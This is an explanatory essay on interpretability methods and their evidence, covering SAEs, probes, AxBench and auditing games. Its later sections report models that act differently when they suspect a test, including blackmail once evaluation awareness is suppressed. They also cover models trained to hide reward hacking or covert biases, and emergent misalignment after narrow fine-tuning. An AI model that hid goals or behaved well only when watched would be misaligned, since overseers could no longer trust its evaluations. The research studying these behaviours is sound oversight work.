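Gao's interpretable GPT-1 would be of little use unless its explanations matched what the network does. Researchers already claim such a match for many features and a smaller number of circuits, so sceptics can test on existing work whether interpretations merely look convincing.

### What a faithfulness score measures

Take the sentence that GPT-2 small has to continue with "Mary" and not "John". Researchers measure the model's preference by subtracting the score it gives one name from the score it gives the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model prefers "Mary" by 4.0. The preference drops to 0.5 when they ablate everything, and it is 3.3 when they leave only the circuit running. The usual faithfulness score is then:

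(circuit − fully ablated) / (full model − fully ablated) = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8

The circuit restores 80 per cent of the performance lost through ablation. Barez and colleagues give formulas of the same form for circuits and SAEs. For an SAE, researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

The score depends partly on choices unrelated to the circuit, such as the unit used to measure the model's preference. If the model chooses only between the two names, preferences of 4.0, 3.3 and 0.5 correspond to probabilities of 98, 96 and 62 per cent for "Mary". Calculated from those probabilities, the same circuit scores 0.95. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that switching between such measures can also change which components look most important.

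The type of ablation matters too. Setting components to zero can put the network in a state that no real text would produce. Replacing their values with averages over similar sentences preserves useful information, which is why Gao averaged over all the training text.

An average score can also hide poor matches on individual prompts. If parts of the model outside the circuit reduce the preference for the right answer, the circuit has a stronger preference without them, and a preference of 4.7 would give a score of 1.2. If the circuit scores 1.2 on one prompt and 0.4 on another, the average is again 0.8, although the circuit describes the model poorly on both. Barez and colleagues mention a newer formula that keeps every score between 0 and 1, but researchers who use it still have to choose an ablation.

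The choice of prompts can also mislead researchers. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates into Spanish and must choose a gender for "the doctor". If every doctor in the test sentences is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that is active on all of them could stand for "doctor" or for "male". Only the first reading would mean that the model picks the gender from the profession. Researchers can't tell which is right until they try sentences about female doctors or male nurses. Similarly, a real SAE feature for refusing requests, which researchers found in chat data, failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

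Even a perfect score shows only that the explanation's outputs match the model's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this behavioural faithfulness. They want *explanatory* faithfulness, which requires the intermediate values in the explanation to match the model's activations at each layer. For example, if a model has memorised the multiplication table, an explanation in which it computes 4 × 6 by adding 6 four times will correctly predict 24 but be wrong about how the model got there.

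### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team built a stand-in for the model by training a large dictionary of features to replace its MLP blocks. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. An arrow between two features shows how much one directly raises or lowers the other on a given prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, the size of this effect depends on how strongly the source feature is active and how closely its output matches what the target feature responds to.

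Running alone, the stand-in picked the same next word as the real model only about half the time. To draw a graph for one prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the stand-in got wrong at each layer, as *error terms*, which makes its output match the model's exactly. This match is not evidence that the graph is accurate, because even a very poor stand-in would match with all its errors corrected.

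The size of the error terms is more informative, because the graph shows what they influence but not where they come from. In an invented example, a "say Austin" feature receives 2 units of input from "Texas", 1 from "capital" and 2 from error terms, so the graph accounts for three fifths of its input.

Anthropic's team reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The team was candid about these limits, but it judged for itself what was satisfying, and its published cases come from the successful quarter.

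The best evidence for those cases comes from experiments on the real model. In the Dallas example, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with features for California, and Claude answered Sacramento. If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, the swap should not have produced another state's capital. The model also seemed to use a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin, so the two-step route is only part of the explanation.

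In the rhyming example, the first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before writing the second line, Claude already had active features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) later found the same thing in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, using a different method. When the researchers changed the model's apparent plan from "rabbit" to "mouse", the most common endings became "mouse" and "house", though the change worked only about half the time and some of the lines came out odd. Still, matching results from two methods on two models are better evidence than a high score from one method.

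### Readable features in an untrained network

In 2025 Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights and on trained versions of the same models. An automatic system labelled the features and tested how well each label predicted where its feature would be active. Features from the random models were about as interpretable as those from the trained ones, and the usual measures of SAE quality were broadly similar too.

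SAEs can find features in a random network because the network still receives real text, and some of the text's structure survives the random weights. For example, an SAE can recover a feature that is active on one particular word even if the network has never learned anything about that word. Such a feature describes the input rather than anything the network learned in training. Some saliency maps failed a similar randomisation test.

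It means that a good label is very weak evidence by itself, but it doesn't show that the features of trained models are worthless. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature redirected Claude's conversations, and a random network has no sensible behaviour to redirect. Lan and colleagues recommend also running every method on a meaningless baseline, to check that the results get worse.

Low reconstruction error is also weak evidence that the model itself uses the features in an SAE's dictionary. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe experiments in which researchers trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in the larger SAE were missing from the smaller one, and larger SAEs also split or recombined features. If there were one true list of features, a larger dictionary ought to add entries without changing the existing ones. The SAEs may still be useful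 even if the model doesn't use their features.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Circuits have a similar problem. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues studied networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to check every candidate explanation for. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations.

For example, suppose a network labels a text as a question if either of two neurons is active. One responds to question marks and the other to words such as "who" and "why". On a test set of ordinary questions, both neurons are active. A circuit containing only one of them scores a perfect 1, whichever neuron it contains. Ablating either neuron alone doesn't change the label, because the other is still active. Researchers who relied on these tests could therefore reach two contradictory explanations.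 A text such as "who left early", without a question mark, would distinguish between them.

Lan and colleagues report that two peer-reviewed studies of the same behaviour in a neural network reached conflicting conclusions about its mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right and that their methods had made them impossible to compare. Defenders can say the field corrected itself. Sceptics can reply that this took three papers for one behaviour, and a commercial model has a vast number of behaviours to explain.

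How much an explanation's uniqueness matters is debatable. Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. That seems right for a developer who wants to fix a known fault, since any explanation that works will do. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to rule out a fault, because two explanations that agree on every test may disagree on an untested input that triggers the fault.

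### The audits of 2026

In May 2026 Lin and Liu published an audit of ten papers chosen to cover the main methods. None had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of them. Five of the ten treated a score such as faithfulness as if it established the cause, and three partly did so. The other two, which did not, were both critiques of existing methods.

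An experiment may show that altering a direction in a model's activations changes its behaviour without showing that the model normally relies on that direction. In one of the audited papers, altering the apparently correct direction produced the expected change, but so did altering a direction at right angles to it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed the claim that this was an illusion. To trust such experiments, researchers have to assume, for example, that the change didn't activate another route through the model that is normally dormant.

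The audit's figures deserve less weight. One person coded the ten papers. Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers and again found none with a section on assumptions, but these coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, which can't show whether a paper has such a section. The coders also agreed on how far assumptions were disclosed in only 57 per cent of the papers. By Lin and Liu's count, none of the original ten papers contained a test that could have proved its claims wrong. That seems harsh, since an ablation that left the behaviour intact would have counted against a claimed circuit.

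Lin and Liu want authors to follow five steps:

- say in the abstract whether the claim is causal;
- name the strategy that supports it;
- list the assumptions;
- test at least one of them, or say what evidence would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

The fourth step is the most valuable, and the hardest to turn into a formality.

Lee and colleagues, also in May, rated four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict. No family met all three standards. SAEs failed on reproducibility and got a "maybe" on the other two. Probes passed on reproducibility and also got a "maybe" on the other two. Attention maps, which show which earlier words a model attended to, failed on all three. Concept bottleneck models, which must base their answers on concepts that experts have labelled, passed on falsifiability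 but failed on prediction. The ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements, and they don't cover circuits or attribution graphs. They count most against SAEs, whose failure on reproducibility matches the evidence that different dictionaries contain different features.

Barez and colleagues suggest a fuller standard. Researchers would report how well their importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour they explain, and whether the result holds when the random seed or the prompt's wording changes. They would also report whether the parts they identify are necessary, sufficient and specific, and whether people predict the model better with the explanation than without it. They would publish failures and compare their method with random directions and simple probes. Barez and colleagues concede that this would take a lot of resources and that the pass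 marks would be partly arbitrary.

Lan and colleagues would rather have standards develop from a public platform where people post replications and failed experiments that don't amount to a full paper. These calls are not fully independent, since Fazl Barez is an author of three of the four papers.

### What a model is ready to say

Two Anthropic papers from 2026 make new claims about what researchers can read in a model, and both include unusually direct checks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in its activations would change what the model says, at that point in the text or later, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. This gives each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary a direction. By comparing activations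 with these directions, researchers get a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say.

The words the lens shows often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to calculate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the part of the activations that a few of these directions can express at any one time. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the activations' variance.

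They split the model's representation of a concept, such as a sport, into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a part outside it. To test whether the smaller part matters more, they asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, and swapped one item's representation for another's, with both parts scaled to the same size. Swapping the inside part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside part.

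The remaining 5 per cent might have come from the outside part re-creating the concept inside the J-space at a later layer. To check, the researchers fixed the relevant J-space values at their original levels and repeated the swap, and the effect fell to zero. This tests which route the change takes through the network, the sort of test that Lin and Liu found missing.

However, the paper acknowledges that this result partly follows from its method. The researchers chose the directions for their effect on the model's words, so we would expect those directions to affect which word the model names. The more ambitious claim is that the model also reasons with the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues report that after suppressing the J-space, the model still writes fluently but struggles with more complex internal reasoning.

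They call the lens imperfect. It handles only concepts that a single token can express, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. If the J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, understanding it completely would still leave at least nine-tenths of that variation unexplained.

The paper compares the J-space with a theory of how information becomes conscious in the brain, but takes no position on whether Claude has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, discussed the draft with Jack Lindsey in May and June 2026. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they write that the report was still changing then, partly in response to their questions. Few interpretability papers get such scrutiny before they appear, but it does not replace replication. Outsiders can try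 the method on open models, and *J-Space*, a post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example. Only Anthropic can repeat the experiments on Claude's activations.

### Descriptions in ordinary words

Anthropic's other method, the natural language autoencoder, turns activations into prose. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives a single list of activations and writes a few paragraphs about it. A second copy, the reconstructor, estimates the activations from that text. Training rewards the verbaliser when the estimate is close to the original. The estimates explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations, whereas always guessing the average would explain none.

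This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two copies might have developed a private code in which, for instance, the order of the points carried information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

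However, the verbaliser's descriptions often contained false claims. For example, its description of a text about Korean historical records said that the text mentioned a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which it did not. False claims did not become rarer during training, although reconstruction improved, which is strong evidence against judging an explanation by reconstruction error alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. They advise reading the descriptions for themes.

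These checks work because anyone can compare a claim about the text with the text, which isn't possible for a claim about what the model suspects or intends. Even an absurd description is hard to refute. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a recipe. The description is probably wrong about the model, but it would be right if the activations did contain something about dogs.

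Researchers therefore have to confirm the descriptions in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. The descriptions suggested that, long before the model wrote any Russian, it had become fixated on the idea that Russian was the user's first language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and then found such examples. This check is persuasive because the faulty data existed regardless of how accurate the autoencoder was.

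In another case, a rigged tool gave Claude the answer 492 to a sum whose correct answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this and showed that Claude's own answer influenced the response more than the tool's did.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. The case studies show that some of these hypotheses are right but not how many others failed, so a reader can't tell how much to trust a description that hasn't been tested.

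### What each side accepts, and what would settle it

Few people in this dispute doubt that some directions in a model have meaning and influence. Hendrycks and Hiscott rely on such directions in representation engineering, and could accept the J-space swaps without accepting any circuit. The results from random networks and rival circuits support their suspicion of explanations that merely look right. Nanda would probably count the Russian case as a success because it led to a cause that could be checked, and would worry less about whether the description was unique or complete. Gao's standard is the strictest, and by his tests the error terms in an attribution graph are parts that nobody has explained. Anthropic's researchers report the gaps but still use the methods, confirming the results of one with another.

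A fair test would use a random sample of behaviours in a current model, so that researchers couldn't pick the quarter on which their method works. They would write down each explanation and its predictions in advance. Outsiders would then choose the prompts and the type of ablation, and look for inputs on which a rival circuit predicts something different. The researchers would also run the procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. If the predictions held for most behaviours, and were more accurate than those from the rival circuits and the random copy, it would be hard to deny that the explanations describe the model. If the rival circuits predicted just as well, the explanations might still be useful summaries, but researchers would have no grounds for calling them the model's own mechanism.

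## Must it do better than simpler methods?

Even a faithful explanation has to pass a separate test of usefulness. The pragmatists' version of that test is a subtraction:

value of a method = its result − the result of the best cheap method, with comparable effort on both

In a made-up example, a probe catches 90 of 100 harmful requests and a more complicated method catches 93. If another week's work on the probe would have raised its score to 94, the complicated method is no improvement. Comparing scores can also undervalue a method. One that catches only 85 requests might still catch 6 of the 10 that the probe misses, so a developer who used both would catch 96. So a fairer test is how much a method adds to the tools people already have.

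The main objection to this rule is that it penalises early science, since some methods may become useful only when they are nearly complete. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, is decades older than SAEs. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind partly allowed for this, and would have been encouraged if SAEs had come close to the baseline while working in a clearly different way. They also point out that a failed comparison gives later versions a test to improve on, as happened when other researchers turned a failed attempt to remove knowledge with SAEs into a standard evaluation.

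Sam Marks, lead author of Anthropic's planted-flaw study, rejects the premise of the objection. He doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability would make much more possible than the vague, approximate kind does, so he thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, the rough version should be useful already.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

Smith and colleagues chose a task they thought would suit SAEs, which was to detect harmful intent in a user's request even when the request includes a jailbreak that was not in the training data. They expected a probe that reads only a few SAE features to rely on the most relevant concepts, such as danger or violence. They thought a "dense" probe, which reads all the activations, was more likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

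They used Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. Their 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. They attached jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and turned others into harmless tasks, for instance by asking the model only to count the words in the text. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets, with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

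Each classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The dense probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on unfamiliar examples. A probe on a single SAE feature could not separate the training examples. Probes on somewhere between 5 and 20 features could, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

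One control helps to explain why, by showing that the SAE had discarded information that mattered for the task. The researchers trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This probe scored almost as well as the original on familiar data but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data, where it ranked about 1 pair in 20 wrongly, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for the original.

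The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless examples in an early version responded to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They fixed this and other differences in formatting before the main test. The dense probe also benefited from these fixes, so part of its excellent score may be due to the SAE.

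Because the baseline probe scored 0.999, the test could also show only that SAEs were worse than the probe or about as good, not that they were clearly better.

Marks thinks the DeepMind experiment didn't test SAEs' main claims, because it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Even an SAE that split the activations perfectly into understandable concepts might lose to a dense probe on that test. Another commenter on the DeepMind post objected that an SAE looks for the model's own concepts, whereas the labels came from people. The model may have a concept of harm that overlaps closely with the labellers' but isn't the same. On this view, a fairer test would be to predict what the model does, such as whether it will refuse. Nanda's team could reply that developers need to detect harm as people define it, which a probe does.

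### A hundred and thirteen more datasets

A single task can be a bad match for a method, so in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 tasks. Each was a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They compared SAE probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and tuned each of the five.

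Their scoring rule, the "quiver of arrows", applies the fairer version of the baseline rule. A hypothetical practitioner has a quiver of five methods, picks whichever does best on validation data, and measures it on held-out test data. The practitioner then adds SAE probes to the quiver and repeats the procedure to see whether the test score rises. The practitioner never sees the test data while choosing, so a method can't win just because one of its many versions gets lucky on the test.

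With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them as an option slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen because a method sometimes scores best on the validation data by chance.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help most where data were poor, so they next cut the training examples to as few as 2, made one answer as rare as 1 in 20, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, such as by using another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, ordinary logistic regression generally did better than SAE probes.

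The researchers also looked at why SAE probes failed after such a shift. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the probe used eight features, including one that responded to mentions of living rooms and another that responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that an AI system judged most relevant raised the score by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another. Being able to read the features is an advantage because it let the researchers repair the probe, but they did so only after it had failed.

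Kantamneni's team wanted SAEs to outperform simpler methods, and had earlier published more hopeful results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", and that the improvements disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

### AxBench

Researchers hoped SAEs would be useful for detecting concepts and for steering, which means making a model bring a concept into its answers. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both. It sampled 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features for two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, an AI system wrote 144 examples to train the simpler methods.

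A language model then gave every steered answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives an overall score of zero. A model that can talk only about the Golden Gate Bridge therefore scores badly, even though its answers include the concept.

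| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the new method in the paper | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
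| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

The difference between average activations on examples with and without the concept detected it as well as any other method. Using those examples to choose the SAE feature greatly improved the feature's detection score, but only to about the level of a word-counting program that uses no information from inside the model. For steering, prompting worked much better than the other methods.

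The paper's subtitle, that "even simple baselines" beat SAEs, is too broad for steering. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than SAEs, as did several other simple methods. The best simple method therefore depends on whether the task is detection or steering.

SAEs also compare badly on cost. Training text for the supervised methods cost less than $0.00006 per example to generate, or under a cent per concept, so text for 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. Training a large SAE is a major expense. But unlike the supervised methods, an SAE doesn't need somebody to name the concept first.

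The concepts came from the SAEs' own labels, so each had a feature that was supposed to match it. This could favour the SAEs, but it puts them at a disadvantage when a label is wrong. Wu and colleagues accept that the automatic system that wrote the labels leaned towards particular words and missed more abstract ideas, so the scores partly reflect bad labelling.

The three studies are also less independent than they look. Nanda is an author of two of them, and all three relied mainly on DeepMind's family of SAEs for Gemma 2, though Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on a Llama model with other SAEs. These results did not come from hostile outsiders. Christopher Potts, an author of *AxBench*, defends the field against its critics.

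### A rebuttal from better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether poor feature labels explained the weak results of SAE steering. They replaced the labels with tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature that was active in posts tagged "baseball" and seldom elsewhere, for example, got that label. They then steered with the 50 best matches. On several of the sites, SAE steering performed about as well as *AxBench* had reported for LoRA, but it still did worse than prompting.

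This shows that some SAE features steer much better than *AxBench* suggested. It doesn't show that SAEs have caught up with fine-tuning, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the earlier paper and didn't run LoRA on their own concepts. Those concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than it had in *AxBench*. They also searched for the features that best fitted any available label, whereas a developer usually starts with a concept and needs a feature for it. With 50 good matches among 131,000 features, there may well be none for that concept.

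They also say that *AxBench* used one steering strength for every feature, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept. Tuning is unlikely to explain the difference anyway. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features under their old labels, they got results similar to the original ones, which suggests that the difference comes from the choice of features and labels.

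They find it a little unfair to compare SAEs with prompting, since developers train these models to follow prompts. They concede that this doesn't matter in practice, for example to a user who only wants a poem about baseball. They call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful in research than in a product.

### When a prompt is not enough

Some tasks are badly suited to prompting. If a model suspects it is being tested, telling it otherwise may not help, because a tester would say the same thing. Nanda's leading example of useful work on a model's internals is a case of this kind.

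Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour and measured a rate of 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one it chose the most ethical action available. Jack Lindsey's team built a steering vector for this evaluation awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the measured rate rose to roughly 8 per cent.

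The best vector came from a single contrastive pair, two prompts that differ in the respect the researchers care about, and SAE features did not beat it. Nanda says that a year earlier his team would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept.

The obvious alternative was to write more realistic tests, but Nanda thinks this is very hard to keep up, partly because models can recognise text that another model wrote. So in this case, methods that used the model's internals did better than the available methods that didn't, and the simplest internal method did at least as well as the complicated one.

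A serious confound is that subtracting the vector may have done more than remove the suspicion. If the vector also contained something related to good or bad conduct, subtracting it could have created the bad behaviour that the test then measured. Nanda doesn't believe this happened, but says researchers must check for it. The check is harder because several other vectors in the project completely stopped the model from saying that it suspected a test, yet did not lead it to blackmail anyone. Those vectors may have stopped the model from voicing its suspicion without removing it, or the blackmail under the successful vector may have come from something other than lost suspicion.

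Researchers could separate these explanations by applying the same vector where the model has no reason to suspect a test. If the model misbehaves more there too, the vector is causing misbehaviour directly. They would also need to choose the vector for how well it suppresses suspicion, without looking at the misalignment rate, because picking the one that produced the most misbehaviour would favour vectors that cause it directly. Until somebody has done this, the 8 per cent shows that the original 0 per cent was unreliable, but it isn't a good estimate of the true rate. Nanda also considers today's alignment tests contrived.

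### Finding what nobody was looking for

After these results, DeepMind's team concluded that SAEs are a powerful tool for discovering things nobody expected, but that researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset for it and using a simpler method.

The team's favourite discovery came from Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, who were using SAEs to study why models make things up. They came across some features that seemed to be active only for people or things the model could recall facts about, and others only for those it could not. Steering with these features made the model invent an answer where it would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question. Nanda finds this persuasive because the search that found the features did not involve refusals. The steering result alone would be weak evidence, since many vectors can change whether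 a model answers.

In June 2025 OpenAI researchers reported a discovery with more bearing on safety. It concerned emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They compared SAE features in GPT-4o before and after such training and found that several "persona" features had grown stronger, including one associated with toxic characters. Amplifying that feature made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour in the retrained one.

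Ordinary questions to the model were enough to expose the problem, and a few hundred good training examples were enough to fix it, so neither step required the feature. The SAE pointed to a likely cause that nobody had thought to specify. This counts for little under the rule for methods, but Nanda would judge an insight by whether its predictions come true, and this one's did.

In a few cases SAEs have beaten simpler methods on a known target. One study found them better for building classifiers that detect personal data, though they did worse when the text was only in English. Another found that ablating SAE features was the best way to stop a model writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled examples were scarce. Anthropic's researchers reported that SAE probes were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology, because the probes could gather evidence from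 the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that SAE probes had no consistent advantage of this kind over a non-SAE probe built to read the whole prompt. Smith and colleagues call most such successes niche or contrived.

DeepMind's negative verdict on SAEs came from comparing them with simpler methods, but its positive verdict, that they are useful for discovery, hasn't been tested this way. The evidence for it is a list of good discoveries, with no count of what researchers would have found in the same time by reading a model's outputs or clustering its activations with a standard program. One of the researchers who replied to Marks said it was unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than techniques that need no access to the model's internals. Kantamneni's team had already found the same kind of dataset flaws by reading the texts on which an ordinary probe scored highest.

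### What each side takes from the scores

Hendrycks and Hiscott see the loss on harmful intent as one more disappointment in a long series. *AxBench* partly supports their alternative, representation engineering, because the best detector was a difference between averages, the core of that approach. But the same difference scored 0.239 at steering, far below prompting. Linear artificial tomography, a method from the original work on representation engineering, scored 0.127, below SAEs. Anyone who drops SAEs because they lost to prompting has the same reason to drop representation engineering as a general means of control.

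Marks draws a conclusion less favourable to his own field than DeepMind's. He thinks that when a method from outside interpretability beats an SAE, people should mainly lower their estimate of how much interpretability is needed, not just their opinion of SAEs. He counts most probes as outside methods, because a developer who only wants the classifier's answer never examines the direction it uses. By that definition, the probes in Google's production safeguards, perhaps the field's most practical product, are a success for methods outside interpretability. Nanda's team is happy to claim them, because its remit now includes any useful work on a model's internals, whether or not it counts as interpretability.

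Marks still expects interpretability to beat simpler methods on one type of problem, where nobody can collect data that isolate the thing they want to control. His example is a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender, because the two go together in its training data. His team removed the gender-related SAE features after reading what they responded to, and needed no examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, so he is less sure that the method would work on harder ones, but he still thinks few other techniques could even attempt problems of this type.

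A reader asked whether problems like this arise in practice, given that developers could put the same effort into making the data. Evaluation awareness in Claude may be the best example so far, because convincing test data are so hard to make. Even there, a simpler method needed only one pair of prompts.

A contest on such problems could settle the dispute over present methods. Organisers would choose a dozen jobs before anybody tried a method, including suppressing evaluation awareness in a new model and removing an unwanted cue that the training data can't separate from the right answer. Teams would get equal staff time and computing power, and whatever they used to train an SAE would be divided among the jobs it served. Each team would choose its methods on one set of data, and the organisers would score them on another. If teams with SAEs or their successors did clearly better on most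 of the jobs, Nanda's team would have good reason to reverse its decision. If they did no better through several generations of improved SAEs, the technique would be hard to justify except for discovery, which needs its own contest. Neither result would change Gao's view much, because he expects the benefits to come after researchers understand a network, and no current method provides that understanding.

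## Can it find problems in models before release?

Researchers can compare methods on a list of tasks, but a developer about to release a model has no such list. Anthropic's goal for 2027, to reliably detect most of a model's problems, covers faults that nobody has thought of, including some that the model may have learned to hide. Researchers can score such a search only if someone knows the answer, so they plant a fault in a model and ask others to find it, an exercise they call an auditing game.

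### One hidden objective

The game that Amodei counted among his evidence came from Sam Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic in March 2025. They gave a model the hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). So the task was possible, but four attempts are too few to show how often teams would succeed, because three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent.

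Nanda's team at Google DeepMind thought this was great work, with one important weakness. A small fraction of the documents in the auditors' dataset were obviously suspicious, and these had taught the model its objective. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated search of the training data, and the team thought it highly unclear whether this would work on a real flaw. A developer has its own training data and may as well search it. But if a flaw comes from thousands of examples that each look harmless, there may be no suspicious document to find.

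AI agents can play such a game repeatedly, whereas people can play it only once because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an agent that investigated the same model. It could chat with the model, analyse the training data and use interpretability tools. In one example, those tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by talking to the model.

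A single run solved the game 13 per cent of the time, partly because the agent fixated on its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42 per cent. If runs failed independently and somebody could always recognise a right answer, only four runs would be needed to reach that rate (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43), and ten would reach 75 per cent. So either the runs tended to make the same mistakes, or the pooling often failed to pick out the correct finding.

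Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a search engine that finds training documents by meaning were key to its agent winning the auditing game. This is the best evidence from any auditing game that looking inside a model helps. But it comes from one model with one planted objective, and Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

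*AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that with so few test models, nobody can tell whether a successful tool is good at auditing or only suits the way researchers built the model it was tested on. Sheshadri's team therefore built 56 test models by training Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 concerning behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering every user, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. One version quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

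The researchers trained four versions of a model to show each behaviour. They trained two on sample conversations in which the assistant displayed it, and two on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the assistant had displayed it. The resulting models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, in one of two ways. The milder training used examples of good answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the tougher training also penalised disclosures.

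Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, acted as the investigator. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and most set-ups gave it one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each set-up 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
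|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
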